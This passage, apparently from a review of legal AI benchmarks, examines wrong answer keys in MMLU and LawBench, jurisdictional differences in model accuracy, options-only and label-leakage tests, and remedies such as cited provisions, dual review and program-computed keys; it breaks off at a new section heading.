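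The temporal result is uncertain. For the 42 questions on the validity of precedent, the paper gives a pass rate of 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.0% to 38.7%. That range is wide enough that agents could do considerably worse on these questions than on others. The safest reading is that agents with good search tools handle old changes in the law about as well as other research questions. Users can infer little from this about how agents handle changes made a few months ago.

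Immigration is an extreme case because its rules have changed so quickly. Law360's *Immigration Policy Marked By Uncertainty So Far In 2026* (2026) describes several sudden shifts, including a requirement that green card applicants file from outside the United States and a halt to immigration benefits for anyone whose home country was on the government's travel-ban list. A published rule may also not be in force. Brown's *One Day Before Taking Effect, Federal Court Postpones* describes a final rule that would have given foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists fixed periods of stay, instead of letting them remain for as long as they kept their status. A federal court postponed the rule one day before it was due to take effect. A model that finds the rule but misses the court order will give a confident wrong answer with a genuine citation. This problem should be much smaller in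 areas of law that change slowly, such as the sale of goods.

### The same problem in different places

Comparing a model's knowledge of two legal systems is difficult because their laws differ in size and structure. A model might score higher on one country's tenancy questions just because they are easier. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, avoided this difficulty by starting from people's problems. They took 100 posts from the forum collection that LegalBench also uses, rewrote them to remove clues about location, and asked about each problem as if it had occurred in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In one scenario, a tenant's landlord still hasn't returned the deposit 45 days after the lease ended.

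Three models from late 2024 had to answer questions and summarise a law that supported each answer. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then compared each summary with the text of the law. They found errors in 45% of summaries for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and major errors in 24%, 37% and 46% respectively. Current models should make fewer mistakes, so the pattern across areas of law is more useful than the rates themselves.

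The models did worse in Sydney than in Los Angeles on housing problems, with error rates of 79% and 55%, but about the same on employment problems, at 41% and 43%. In Australia, a national statute governs most employment, while each state has its own tenancy law. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy statute 32 times and summarised it wrongly every time. Curran's group suggest that models learn less about laws that fewer people live under and write about. If so, a housing score measured in California is a poor guide to how well models handle housing law in Sydney, even when an employment score transfers quite well. Each error rate is based on only 25 scenarios, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

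Strong recent models seem to have closed much of this gap on simple questions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies Chinese, Californian and German law to the same scenarios. When a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, for instance, the contract may need a guardian's approval in China and Germany, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion in 99.6% of cases. Weaker models did worst on German law. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 94.8% on Chinese law and 57.1% on German law.

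The scores are near-perfect partly because of how Yang's group selected the questions. They kept a question only if three AI models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on the answer and cited the right law. Legal professionals then reviewed the remaining questions. This selection process removes doubtful questions, but it also removes questions that strong models get wrong, which are the most likely to reveal a difference between countries.

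A matching task was harder. Given a pool of possible conclusions, the model had to assign the right one to each of three jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three correctly 86.9% of the time, but GPT-5.6 did so only 43.7% of the time. Yang's group take this as evidence that models confuse legal systems. GPT-5.6's low score could instead come from trouble with the answer format. It got each jurisdiction right only 47% to 51% of the time, so when it failed, it usually got all three wrong, whereas swapping two would have left the third correct.

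Comparisons become less reliable when researchers use each country's existing court records in place of matched problems. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave models the same tasks on decisions from five European countries. Seven of the models identified the type of court in 99% to 100% of French decisions but in only 52% to 60% of Polish ones. This gap may not reflect a difference in the models' knowledge of the two legal systems. Decisions of France's highest civil and criminal court begin with the court's name, and a simple keyword search got 84% of the French decisions right. On the Polish decisions, the same method did no better than always guessing the same category. The French prompt also offered three categories, while the Polish prompt offered six.

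Even within one country, the answers can come from different kinds of sources. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) builds its benchmark from tables comparing every state's unemployment insurance law. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile the tables, which takes a small team about six months. The questions include whether a state defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. The state laws share a federal framework, so the questions are closely comparable across states.

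The five models, all from 2024, received relevant passages of each state's law along with the question. Their average F1 score still ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Some of that spread must be due to chance, since the 1,272 yes-or-no questions that Hariri and Ho added average only 24 for each of 53 jurisdictions.

Supplying the passages raised the score by 0.30 for Idaho but only 0.05 for California, and the gains were generally smaller in states with more people. One explanation is that the models could already answer more questions about those states' law without the passages, which would fit the results for Los Angeles and Sydney. Hariri and Ho also tested 2,970 measures of state policy and institutions, and none predicted the gains after they corrected for the number of tests.

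A low score for one state can mean that its law is harder to interpret, or that the rule is in a document the model wasn't given. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), which examines AI surveys of statutes across all fifty states, points out that many states implement their programs through regulations, administrative interpretations or policy guidance. A system that searches only the statutes will miss a rule set out in those documents and report that the state doesn't have one. The benchmark then records a mistake, although the system read the statute correctly.

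## Audits of answer keys

A model can also lose a point for a correct answer because the key is wrong. Auditors find out how often this happens by checking the key's answers one by one against the statute, court decisions or exam they came from. Researchers have audited parts of MMLU and LawBench and found enough faults to make small differences between scores hard to trust.

### How a key goes wrong

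Some errors come from copying. Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, describe MMLU items for which the original source gives B as the answer but the benchmark gives C, and others in which a program split one option into two. Similar errors arose when Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a program to convert Ukraine's exam questions for future appeal judges into data. The state commission that examines the candidates had published them as 1,672 pages of tables. In 942 items the program missed the question's number, which would have merged two neighbouring questions into one with eight options. Ovcharov repaired these, and a second program that shared no code with the first confirmed the answer key for 98.4% of the 11,990 usable questions. Copying errors are the easiest to find because the benchmark can be compared with the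 original, but this can't reveal a mistake in the original.

Other keys are wrong because somebody misread the law. One LawBench task has 500 questions from Chinese legal advice sites, each with a reference answer. In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found one answer stating that all property owners must sign the contract with the company that services their buildings. Under article 939 of the Civil Code, a contract that the owners' committee has lawfully signed binds every owner. An owner who believed this answer could wrongly conclude that the contract didn't apply to them.

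Some of LawBench's answer keys are out of date. In one task, the model must recite an article of a Chinese statute. The benchmark's makers collected these articles before September 2023, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *PoliLegalLM* that the legislature had since amended some of them. The keys still use the old text, so a model that recites the current text scores lower than one that learned only the old version.

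Sometimes the key is right only for a particular place or time that the question doesn't specify. MMLU's professional law questions assume American law without stating it, and Gema's group considers this kind of missing context especially hard for auditors to catch. Dates also matter. In one of LawBench's advice questions, a parent who drove drunk in 2011 asks whether this will keep their child out of an aviation school. Drunk driving became a crime in China on May 1, 2011, so the parent has a criminal record only if the offence came later. The parent said that drunk driving wasn't yet a crime at the time, but the reference answer ignored this.

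The last kind of error arises where courts disagree. For example, whether a bankrupt person's piano is "reasonably necessary", and so protected from creditors, depends on the court, so neither yes nor no is a correct entry in the answer key. Careful benchmark makers leave such questions out.

### What the audits found

The table lists the main results. The percentages measure different things, so they don't rank the benchmarks by quality.

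| Material | Who looked for faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU professional law, 100 random questions | People, one question at a time | 18% faulty, including 2% with a wrong key |
| MMLU international law, 100 random questions | People, one question at a time | 5% faulty, including 2% with a wrong key |
| LawBench legal advice, 500 answers | A language model, then legal professionals | 68% corrected |
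| LawBench recitation of statutes, 500 items | The developers of a legal model | About 8% removed, a date added to the rest |
| Ukrainian judges' exam, 12,415 questions | The commission that wrote the exam | 3.1% withdrawn |

The MMLU audit has the clearest design because its sample was random. Fourteen annotators checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They first decided whether the question and the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the one in the key. They searched for each question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, looked for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar sources. Gema and colleagues estimate from this sample that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

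Professional law was the fourth-worst subject, after virology, logical fallacies and college chemistry. Of the 100 law questions sampled, 18 were faulty: 11 had more than one right answer, five had an unclear question or unclear options, and only two had a wrong key. The rate of wrong keys is therefore about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 7%. For all faults together, the range is 12% to 27%. The annotators tested how well they agreed with one another in five subjects, not including law. This matters because two competent readers can disagree about whether a second option is also right under American law.

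When Gema's group counted only the sound questions, Qwen2 72B rose from tenth place to second in professional law, and GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Much of that movement could be chance, because only 82 sound questions remained and the standard error of a score near 70% was about five points. All ten models scored between 61% and 77%. The audit is stronger evidence that MMLU's law questions have faults than that those faults changed the ranking.

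A benchmark's errors can stay in use after someone publishes corrections. Gema's group published their annotations as a separate dataset and did not change MMLU's own labels. They also found that MMLU-Pro, a harder test that other researchers built from MMLU in 2024 and partly re-annotated, still contained errors from the original.

The most striking figure in the table is the 68% for LawBench's legal advice answers, or 340 of 500. Lu and colleagues used a language model to flag doubtful answers and draft replacements, and legal professionals then reviewed both line by line. The 68% should not be read as the key's error rate, because several of the faults in the eight published examples are omissions. One answer never settled whether the person who wrote a cheque could stop payment, and another did not address how the asker could keep part of a pension when a court freezes it. Other answers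 were plainly wrong or irrelevant, such as one about missed payments given to a question about recovering real estate. Even if only half of the 340 answers were wrong in law, the key would be wrong for about a third of the task.

Lu's group corrected these answers to test JurisMA, their own system for legal advice, and it came first on the corrected version by most measures. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer, JurisMA scored 31.1 and GPT-4o 24.5. Language models, supervised by the same team, had helped write both the new reference answers and the 43,000 examples in JurisMA's training data, so JurisMA may have gained points by writing in the same style. That is probably not the whole explanation, because human raters also scored it higher for legal soundness, by 4.14 to 3.54, but corrections by an independent team would be more convincing.

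The other LawBench audit has a similar conflict of interest but a smaller effect. Huang's group removed recitation items that were evidently wrong even when the benchmark came out. They list 462 items for this task and 500 for every other, which implies that they removed 38. Their own model, PoliLegalLM, then had the highest LawBench average in their comparison, 60.95 against 59.74 for the runner-up. Recitation is one of 20 equally weighted tasks, so a 1.2-point lead would require a 24-point change on that task alone. The removals almost certainly didn't put PoliLegalLM first, but they make the group's scores not strictly comparable with LawBench scores in other papers.

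The two audits together cover only two of LawBench's 20 tasks, and their error rates probably don't carry over to the others. Several of the criminal tasks take their answer keys from court judgments. A key that records the charge on which a court convicted someone can contain copying errors, but the judgment it comes from can't be wrong about what the court decided, whereas an answer from an advice site can be wrong about the law.

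Official exams can contain faulty questions too, as Ukraine's judges' exam shows. The commission marked 385 of its own questions (3.1%) as withdrawn, possibly because of a wrong key, a repealed rule or something more trivial, so 3.1% is not a key error rate. But a benchmark maker who copied the questions without the marks would have kept all 385. Ovcharov also found five malformed questions in the published document, one with a blank option and four with two identical options.

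### What wrong keys do to a score

The effect of key errors depends on how a model behaves on the faulty items as well as on how many there are. Let *e* be the key error rate, *a* the model's accuracy on items with a sound key, and *g* the chance that it picks the wrongly keyed answer on the rest. The observed score is

S = (1 − e) · a + e · g

If 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a weaker model can outscore a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model answers 95% of the correctly keyed items correctly and picks the wrong keyed answer on 5% of the rest. It scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. If the weaker model answers only 90% of the correctly keyed items correctly but picks the wrong keyed answer on 60% of the rest, it scores 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 87%.

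A model can have a high *g* for several reasons. Its training data may include the benchmark itself, with the wrong keys, or the same mistaken web pages that the key's writer relied on. If the law has been amended since the key was written, a model with older training data will tend to match the key, while a newer model that answers under the amended law will be marked wrong. On a benchmark with many outdated keys, a newer model can therefore score lower even when its answers are more accurate.

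In general, the better model scores lower than the weaker one when its real lead on the sound items is smaller than *e*/(1 − *e*) times the difference between the two values of *g*. In the example that difference is 0.55, so a key error rate of 10% can erase a real lead of up to six points. At 2%, the rate in MMLU's professional law sample, the limit is about one point.

By the same formula, key errors can also create a lead between equally good models. Claude Fable 5 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 1.7 points on Vals AI's LegalBench table. If their values of *g* differed by 0.55, a key error rate of 3% would produce that lead even if the models were equally good. Nothing suggests that this explains the lead, but the lead is too small to rule it out.

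Wrong keys also limit the score a model can get from legally correct answers. A model that always gave the legally correct answer would have *a* = 1 and *g* = 0, so it would score 1 − *e*. If 10% of the keys are wrong, that score is 90%, and any model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong keys.

Questions with several right answers further lower the score a perfect lawyer could expect. Of the 100 professional law questions in the MMLU audit, the lawyer would get the 82 sound ones right and lose the two with a wrong key. On the 11 with more than one right answer, the lawyer would match the key about half the time if two options are right, which adds 5.5 points. The five unclear questions would add between zero and five points, for a total between 87.5% and 92.5%. A score of 95% on these questions would therefore not mean that a model knows more law than the lawyer.

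Gema's group noticed that models did at least as well on the faulty professional law questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the questions, since a model shouldn't otherwise match a faulty key. This inference is weak for law, because on 11 of the 18 faulty questions the keyed answer may well be one of the right ones, so a model can match it by knowing the law. Bar exam questions often ask for the best answer, and a model that has learned the conventions of the exam may recognise which of two defensible options the examiner wanted. Eighteen questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

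Models can still make real mistakes on a benchmark where the best ones all have nearly the same score. Researchers often retire a benchmark once scores level off at around 90% to 95%, and attribute the remaining errors to bad labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills, none of them legal. On most of the 15, bad labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But after the bad items were removed or corrected, there were still no perfect scores on most of the benchmarks. For instance, most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, failed to pick the coffee when asked what "got full of ink" after somebody stirred coffee with a pen.

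Likewise, the top scores on LegalBench are about 88%, and the missing 12 points could come from wrong keys, hard questions, or weaknesses that the best models share because they learn from similar data. If the models miss different items, wrong keys can't be the main reason, because well-informed models would all lose the point on an item with a wrong key. If they all miss the same items and give the same alternative answer, the cause could well be a wrong key, but it could also be a shared misconception, such as one based on an old version of a statute. Someone has to look up the law to find out which it is.

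Under all-pass scoring, a single wrong rubric point makes a correct answer fail, so key errors affect more questions when rubrics are longer. If 1% of rubric points were wrong, scattered at random, 9% of questions would contain a wrong point at nine points per question, which is about the average in Legal Research Bench. At 60 points, the average in Harvey's public tasks, 45% would. A long rubric therefore needs a much lower error rate per point than a multiple-choice test needs per question.

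### Citing the provision for each key

The simplest remedy is to record which legal provision supports each keyed answer, so that anyone can check it. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may do without a parent. The keyed answer is to make minor everyday transactions, and one of the wrong options replaces "minor" with "various". A reader who knows that the rule is in article 31 of the Civil Code can check the answer in a minute. Citations also make a benchmark easier to maintain. When a legislature amends a section, maintainers can search for every item that cites it and review only those.

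A citation doesn't prove that the author read the provision correctly, and one provision is often not enough. In the drunk driving question, citing only the article of the Criminal Law that makes drunk driving a crime would support the wrong conclusion. The right answer also depends on the date the article took effect and the principle that criminal laws don't apply to earlier conduct. Listing every relevant authority is even harder in common-law countries, where the rule may be spread over a series of court decisions.

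### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

A second lawyer can catch what the first one missed. CrossLex, the benchmark that applies Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts, has one of the more elaborate procedures of this kind. It has six stages:

1. Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal issues that arise in all three jurisdictions. For each issue they recorded each jurisdiction's rule, the conclusion it leads to and the supporting authorities.
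2. They wrote seven sets of facts per issue, 385 in all, without any clues to the jurisdiction.
3. A language model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, turned these into multiple-choice questions. It built the wrong options from typical mistakes, such as applying another jurisdiction's rule.
4. Three other models answered each question without seeing the key. A question survived only if all three picked the same answer and cited authorities that matched the recorded ones.
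5. Two reviewers with legal training, assigned according to the jurisdictions they knew, checked each remaining question independently. They looked at the answer, the citations and the wrong options, and could accept, revise or reject the question. If they disagreed, an adjudication based on the official legal sources settled the point.
6. The team removed duplicates and assembled the final 6,149 questions.

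How well the fifth stage works depends on the reviewers' independence. If each reviewer overlooks one wrong key in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook only one in 25. If they learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, both could overlook one in five, and no one would call in the adjudicator because the reviewers agreed. The reviewers also checked an existing answer, which makes them more likely to accept a mistake than if they had answered the question from scratch. If a benchmark maker publishes how often the reviewers disagreed before adjudication, readers have a rough measure of how settled the keys are.

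The procedure also takes a lot of labor. Reviewing each of 6,149 questions twice, at ten minutes per review, would take people with legal training about 2,050 hours. Open-ended questions take far longer to check.

### Putting a date in the question

Huang's group kept most of LawBench's recitation items by adding a phrase to the prompt that asks for the law as of September 2023. This takes almost no work and stops the scoring from penalising models for knowing the newer text. A dated question can also stay valid indefinitely, because later amendments don't change what the law was at that time.

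Adding a date fixes a question only if the key was right on that date. If the benchmark's makers copied a provision in early 2023 and the legislature amended it that summer, the key is still wrong for a question dated after the amendment. The date also changes what the question measures, because the model has to recall a version of the statute that may no longer apply. That ability is useful for judging past events, like the parent's offence in 2011. But people who ask a chatbot about their rights usually want current law, and a benchmark of old dated questions won't show the weakness on recent rules that models had in immigration law.

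### Computing the answer from the statute

OpenExempt, the benchmark on property that bankrupt people may keep, uses a program to produce its answer keys. Servantez and colleagues encoded the exemption rules of federal law and five states in a form the program can apply, including dollar limits, limits per item, mutually exclusive rules and rules that let a debtor use the unused part of another exemption. Experts also labelled more than 500 possessions, from vehicles to household goods, with the exemptions that apply to each in every jurisdiction. The program then generates a fictional debtor, draws possessions from the list and computes the right answer.

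Computing the answers with a program matters because exemptions interact, and a person working through 9,765 items by hand would make mistakes. Under the federal limit of $4,450 for a vehicle, a debtor with a car worth $6,000 has $1,550 unprotected. A general exemption may cover that amount, and it can be larger if the debtor has not used up the exemption for a home. But any part of it used for the car can't protect other possessions. The program searches through the legally valid ways of dividing the exemptions and abandons any partial solution that can't beat the best one found so far.

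This approach also makes amendments easier to handle. After a change like the 2025 rise in the vehicle limit, the maintainers of an ordinary benchmark would have to find and recalculate every affected key. In OpenExempt, they can change one number and generate the questions again. To keep the facts accurate, Servantez's group had language models suggest phrasings, which a legal professional screened and the program fills in as templates. A model writing each story freely could have changed a material fact without anybody noticing.

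A mistake in the encoding, however, affects every item that uses it. If an expert attached the wrong exemption to a piano, the program would compute a wrong answer for every debtor who owns one. These errors are easy to fix once somebody finds them. More fundamentally, the method only suits rules that work like a calculation. Servantez's group had to leave out provisions with vague standards and others whose logic they couldn't encode. The method would probably work quite well for tax and benefit rules, but not for most of negligence or family law.

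### Using models to find suspicious keys

Checking every key by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly use models to select items for review. Vendrow's group gave each question to several strong models and inspected by hand every item that at least one of them got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions. This works because good models' answers tend to differ from a wrong key. Models are better at flagging suspicious items than at judging whether they are faulty. In 2024, Gema's group asked models to classify MMLU items as sound or faulty. Their best setup caught about 84% of the faulty items but also flagged many sound ones. Today's models would surely do better, but a person still has to decide whether each flagged item is faulty.

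This method can't find a wrong key that matches the models' answers, so Vendrow and colleagues call their error counts a lower bound. More seriously, the errors it misses all raise the models' scores.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 have a wrong key. A model correctly answers 855 of the 900 items with a correct key. On 60 of the wrongly keyed items it gives the legally correct answer, and on the other 40 it makes the same mistake as the key. The auditors check every item on which the model and the key disagree, so they correct the 60 wrong keys but miss the other 40. The table compares the model with a lawyer who answers every item correctly.

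| | Truly correct | Score before the audit | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 91.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Perfect lawyer | 100% | 90% | 96% |

The audit raises both scores by six points, so the gap between them stays at half a point, but the true gap is 8.5 points. The model's score goes from two points too low to four points too high, and the benchmark now has a reputation for being clean.

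The fourth stage of CrossLex is a stricter version of this filter. Two of the three models it uses, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are closely related to GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had near-perfect scores on questions about a single jurisdiction. This relationship doesn't fully explain the scores, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 84.8% even though the third model in the filter was an earlier DeepSeek model.

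Auditors can also bias the key toward the models by accepting a model's answer too readily when it differs from the key. The risk is greatest when the model also drafts the replacement, as in the audit of LawBench's advice answers, because a tired reviewer may approve fluent text with a plausible citation. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working out their own answer before they see the model's, and by using models from several developers, since those models' mistakes should overlap less.

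The best protection is to check some items the models did not flag. In the invented example, the model's answer matches the key on 895 items, and 40 of those keys are wrong. A lawyer who checked 100 of the 895 at random would find four or five wrong keys on average. The auditors could use that result to estimate how much the cleaned score still overstates the model's accuracy.

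## Experiments that remove the question or hide the answer

An item can have a correct key and still be a poor test of law. A model may be able to pick the right option without reading the question, or find the answer printed in the document it has to classify. It may also have seen the item in training. Researchers check for these problems by removing part of the item, such as the question, the words that reveal the answer or the original figures, and measuring how far the score falls.

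### Hiding the question

An options-only test gives a model the answer options without the question. If the model needs the question, it should do no better than chance (25%). Ovcharov ran this test on UA-JudgeExam, the benchmark of 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for future appeal judges. The prompt explained that the legal question was hidden and asked for the letter of the most likely correct option. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received each set of options in eight random orders and chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time.

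Haiku 4.5's successes were concentrated in a minority of questions. It never chose the keyed answer in 3,517 questions (29%), but chose it in all eight orders in 1,419 (12%). Guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one question in the whole bank.

The question about what a child under 14 may do without a parent shows how this can happen. The table gives the question's four options in English.

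| Option | Status for a child under 14 |
|---|---|
| A. Exercise property rights in protected intellectual works | Wrong: the Civil Code gives young children only personal rights here, not property rights |
| B. Dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name | Wrong: not among a young child's rights |
| **C. Perform minor everyday transactions** | The key, from article 31 |
| D. Perform various everyday transactions | Wrong: the code says "minor" |

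A lawyer could discard D at once, and someone who knows the code well could work out the hidden question. Under article 32, people aged 14 to 17 may do A, B and C, so a question with only one right answer can't be about them. It must be about a younger child, for whom only C is right.

Simple cues explain little of Haiku 4.5's success. Always choosing the longest option would score 27.8%, and always choosing the one with the most words would score 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, to check whether examiners had copied the right answers and invented the wrong ones. In 19.6% of questions, the search found exactly one option's opening words, and that option was the correct answer in 65.1% of those questions.

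Ovcharov reports 12.8% accuracy for this search, which is below chance, but counts every question without a single match as a failure. With random guesses on those questions, the search would score about 33%, so copied wording helps somewhat. Better evidence that Haiku 4.5 doesn't depend on copied wording comes from a small sample, where it scored 43% when the key was a verbatim quotation and 35% when it wasn't, a difference that could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, did slightly worse on the quotations.

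### Filtering out the questions that leak

One remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer without seeing the question text. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly in at least five of the eight option orders, which random guessing would achieve less than 3% of the time. On the remaining 8,128 questions, 68% of the bank, Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% from the options alone, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

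These later runs showed each question once, in its published order, so a model's habit of choosing one position could distort its score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered A 92% of the time. The key is at A in 29% of the remaining questions, so the model beat chance without using the content of the options. Ovcharov corrected for this by calculating what each model's habit alone would earn. If a model picks position *j* in a share *q_j* of its answers and the key is there in a share *p_j* of the questions, the habit earns

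H = Σ q_j · p_j

and only the excess over H can come from what the options say. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Model | Options-only score | Score from habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
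| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku 4.5, and only the top four in the table had an excess above 3.1 points. In a second check on 400 questions, Ovcharov placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content would average 25% over the four positions, whichever positions it prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong preference for the last position, scoring 12% with the correct answer at A and 65% with it at D, but it still averaged 36%. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% wherever the correct answer was.

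The filter deleted a third of the questions but lowered GPT-5.6's blind score by only about nine points. The model scored 78.9% from the options alone on a sample of the deleted questions, which gives about 60% for the whole bank when the deleted and remaining questions are weighted by their numbers. Haiku 4.5 could detect only the leaks it could exploit itself, and a stronger model can exploit more.

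The questions left after filtering are those on which Haiku 4.5 tends to choose a wrong option, which puts models with similar tendencies at a disadvantage. Filtering also changes the mix of subjects, because 74% of the administrative law questions remained but only 63% of the criminal law questions did.

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. On 197 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Ovcharov rejects this fix because a model could exploit a score below chance by avoiding the option that looks most likely, but a random guess among the other three would be right only about 28% of the time. The fix looks more promising than Ovcharov allows, though a stronger model might still find a way around it.

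### Why LEXam's options leak nothing

On the 1,655 four-option questions in LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8% when given only the options. With the question included, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%. The options are references such as "i and iii" to numbered statements in the question, so on their own they contain no law for a model to recognise.

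This makes LEXam immune to the options-only test. But the numbered statements are legal propositions, so a model might be able to tell which are good law without reading the facts they are supposed to apply to. Ovcharov's prompt would not have detected this, because it hid the statements along with the rest of the question. A test for it would have to hide the facts and leave the statements visible.

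### Shortcuts and legal knowledge

Answering from the options alone isn't necessarily cheating. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the written reasoning of models that had seen only the options of general-knowledge questions. Models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, or guessed the missing question and answered that. On MMLU, the guessed question matched the real one for 77% of correct answers and 13% of wrong ones. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although these explanations passed several consistency checks.

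*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) turns this distinction into a rule. Three models see only the answer options for each item, choose an answer and guess the question. An LLM judge compares each guess with the real question. An item counts as having a harmful shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer without inferring the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of flagged items from 83% to 6%. It flagged 12% of items on MMLU, with no separate figure for the law subjects. These shares are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators in only 82% of cases.

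Ovcharov did not ask the models to guess the hidden questions, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.6's 26.5-point excess would pass BenchMarker's test. Legal knowledge probably accounts for much of the excess, since length and position explain so little and the models with a large excess are also among the strongest. Familiarity with the wording of statutes could also help. Someone who had read a lot of legislation could reject "various everyday transactions" as unidiomatic without knowing anything about children's rights.

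Even when a model legitimately infers the answer from the choices alone, that limits what its score supports. On a sample of 400 of the remaining questions, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question and 52.4% without it. The question therefore added 43 points, not the 71 that a chance rate of 25% would suggest. Recognizing which of four sentences is good law is useful, but a client needs someone to find the rule that fits their situation.

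Human experts might also be able to answer from the options alone, but Ovcharov did not give lawyers the options-only test. If Ukrainian lawyers also scored around 40% or 50%, the leak would come from how examiners write questions and would inflate human and machine scores alike. If they scored 25%, the models would be using something that lawyers don't, and comparing exam results would favor the models. A small experiment could distinguish these cases, since ten lawyers answering 40 questions each would give a standard error of about 2.5 points.

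### Answers printed in the document

Classification tasks have no answer options to exploit in this way, but the text may contain the answer, a problem called label leakage. Leakage is common when benchmark builders take their labels from court registries, because the court that assigned the label usually states the same information in its decision. Ovcharov measured leakage in Multi-Legal-Bench, the set of matched tasks on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania.

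The first measurement used a text-search program instead of an AI model. The program searched the opening 1,500 characters of each decision for the names of the possible answers, and chose the most common answer if it found none. It correctly sorted 96% of Dutch decisions into judgments and advisory opinions, which an official called the Procurator General writes for the supreme court.

Some of the leakage came from how the documents were collected. Every Lithuanian decision came with a header from the court website that gave the type of case. After Ovcharov removed the headers, the program's score on that task fell from 75% to 49%.

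Ovcharov then replaced the names of the answers, in all their grammatical forms, with a neutral marker and asked nine models to classify the same documents again. The table covers the six tasks on which the program had scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

| Country and task | Most common answer | Program, original text | Program, masked text | Median change, nine models | Largest loss |
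|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, judgment or opinion | 50% | 96% | 51% | −15.6 points | −47.5 |
| France, type of court | 33% | 84% | 33% | −1.1 | −6.7 |
| France, form of decision | 21% | 45% | 17% | −13.9 | −30.1 |
| Poland, form of decision | 33% | 66% | 33% | −8.3 | −11.6 |
| Lithuania, type of case | 25% | 49% | 25% | −14.8 | −27.2 |
| Czech Republic, form of decision | 50% | 56% | 46% | −15.5 | −26.0 |

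Of the 54 combinations of model and task, 39 showed a statistically significant loss. Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's losses occurred because, without the names, it more often wrote a paragraph where the scoring program expected one word.

A leak in the text doesn't prove that models use it. Most models scored almost as well on the French courts after the names were removed. Masking the Polish decisions also suggests that the models weren't only searching for keywords, since all nine still scored at least 57% while the keyword-search program fell from 66% to 33%. On the original text, seven of the models had scored 67% to 74%, barely above the program.

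Leakage also hid differences between the models. All nine scored above 99% on the original Dutch decisions, but between 52% and nearly 100% on the masked ones. Masking lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score by no more than 4.2 points on any of the six tasks. On the original text, Qwen3 235B was clearly the best model on the French forms of decision and Mistral Large 3 on the Lithuanian cases. After masking, Claude Sonnet 5 led both tasks, by 8.8 and 7.1 points.

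A masked score still doesn't measure legal reasoning. The Dutch documents name the Procurator General's office in their metadata, and the models that did well after masking used that clue. Recognising the type of court or document is also mostly a reading task. The benchmark comes closest to testing legal judgment in a French task that gives the facts of a case without the ruling and asks for the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on it, at 44.2%, compared with 32% for always naming the most common outcome.

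### Predicting employment claims without the clues

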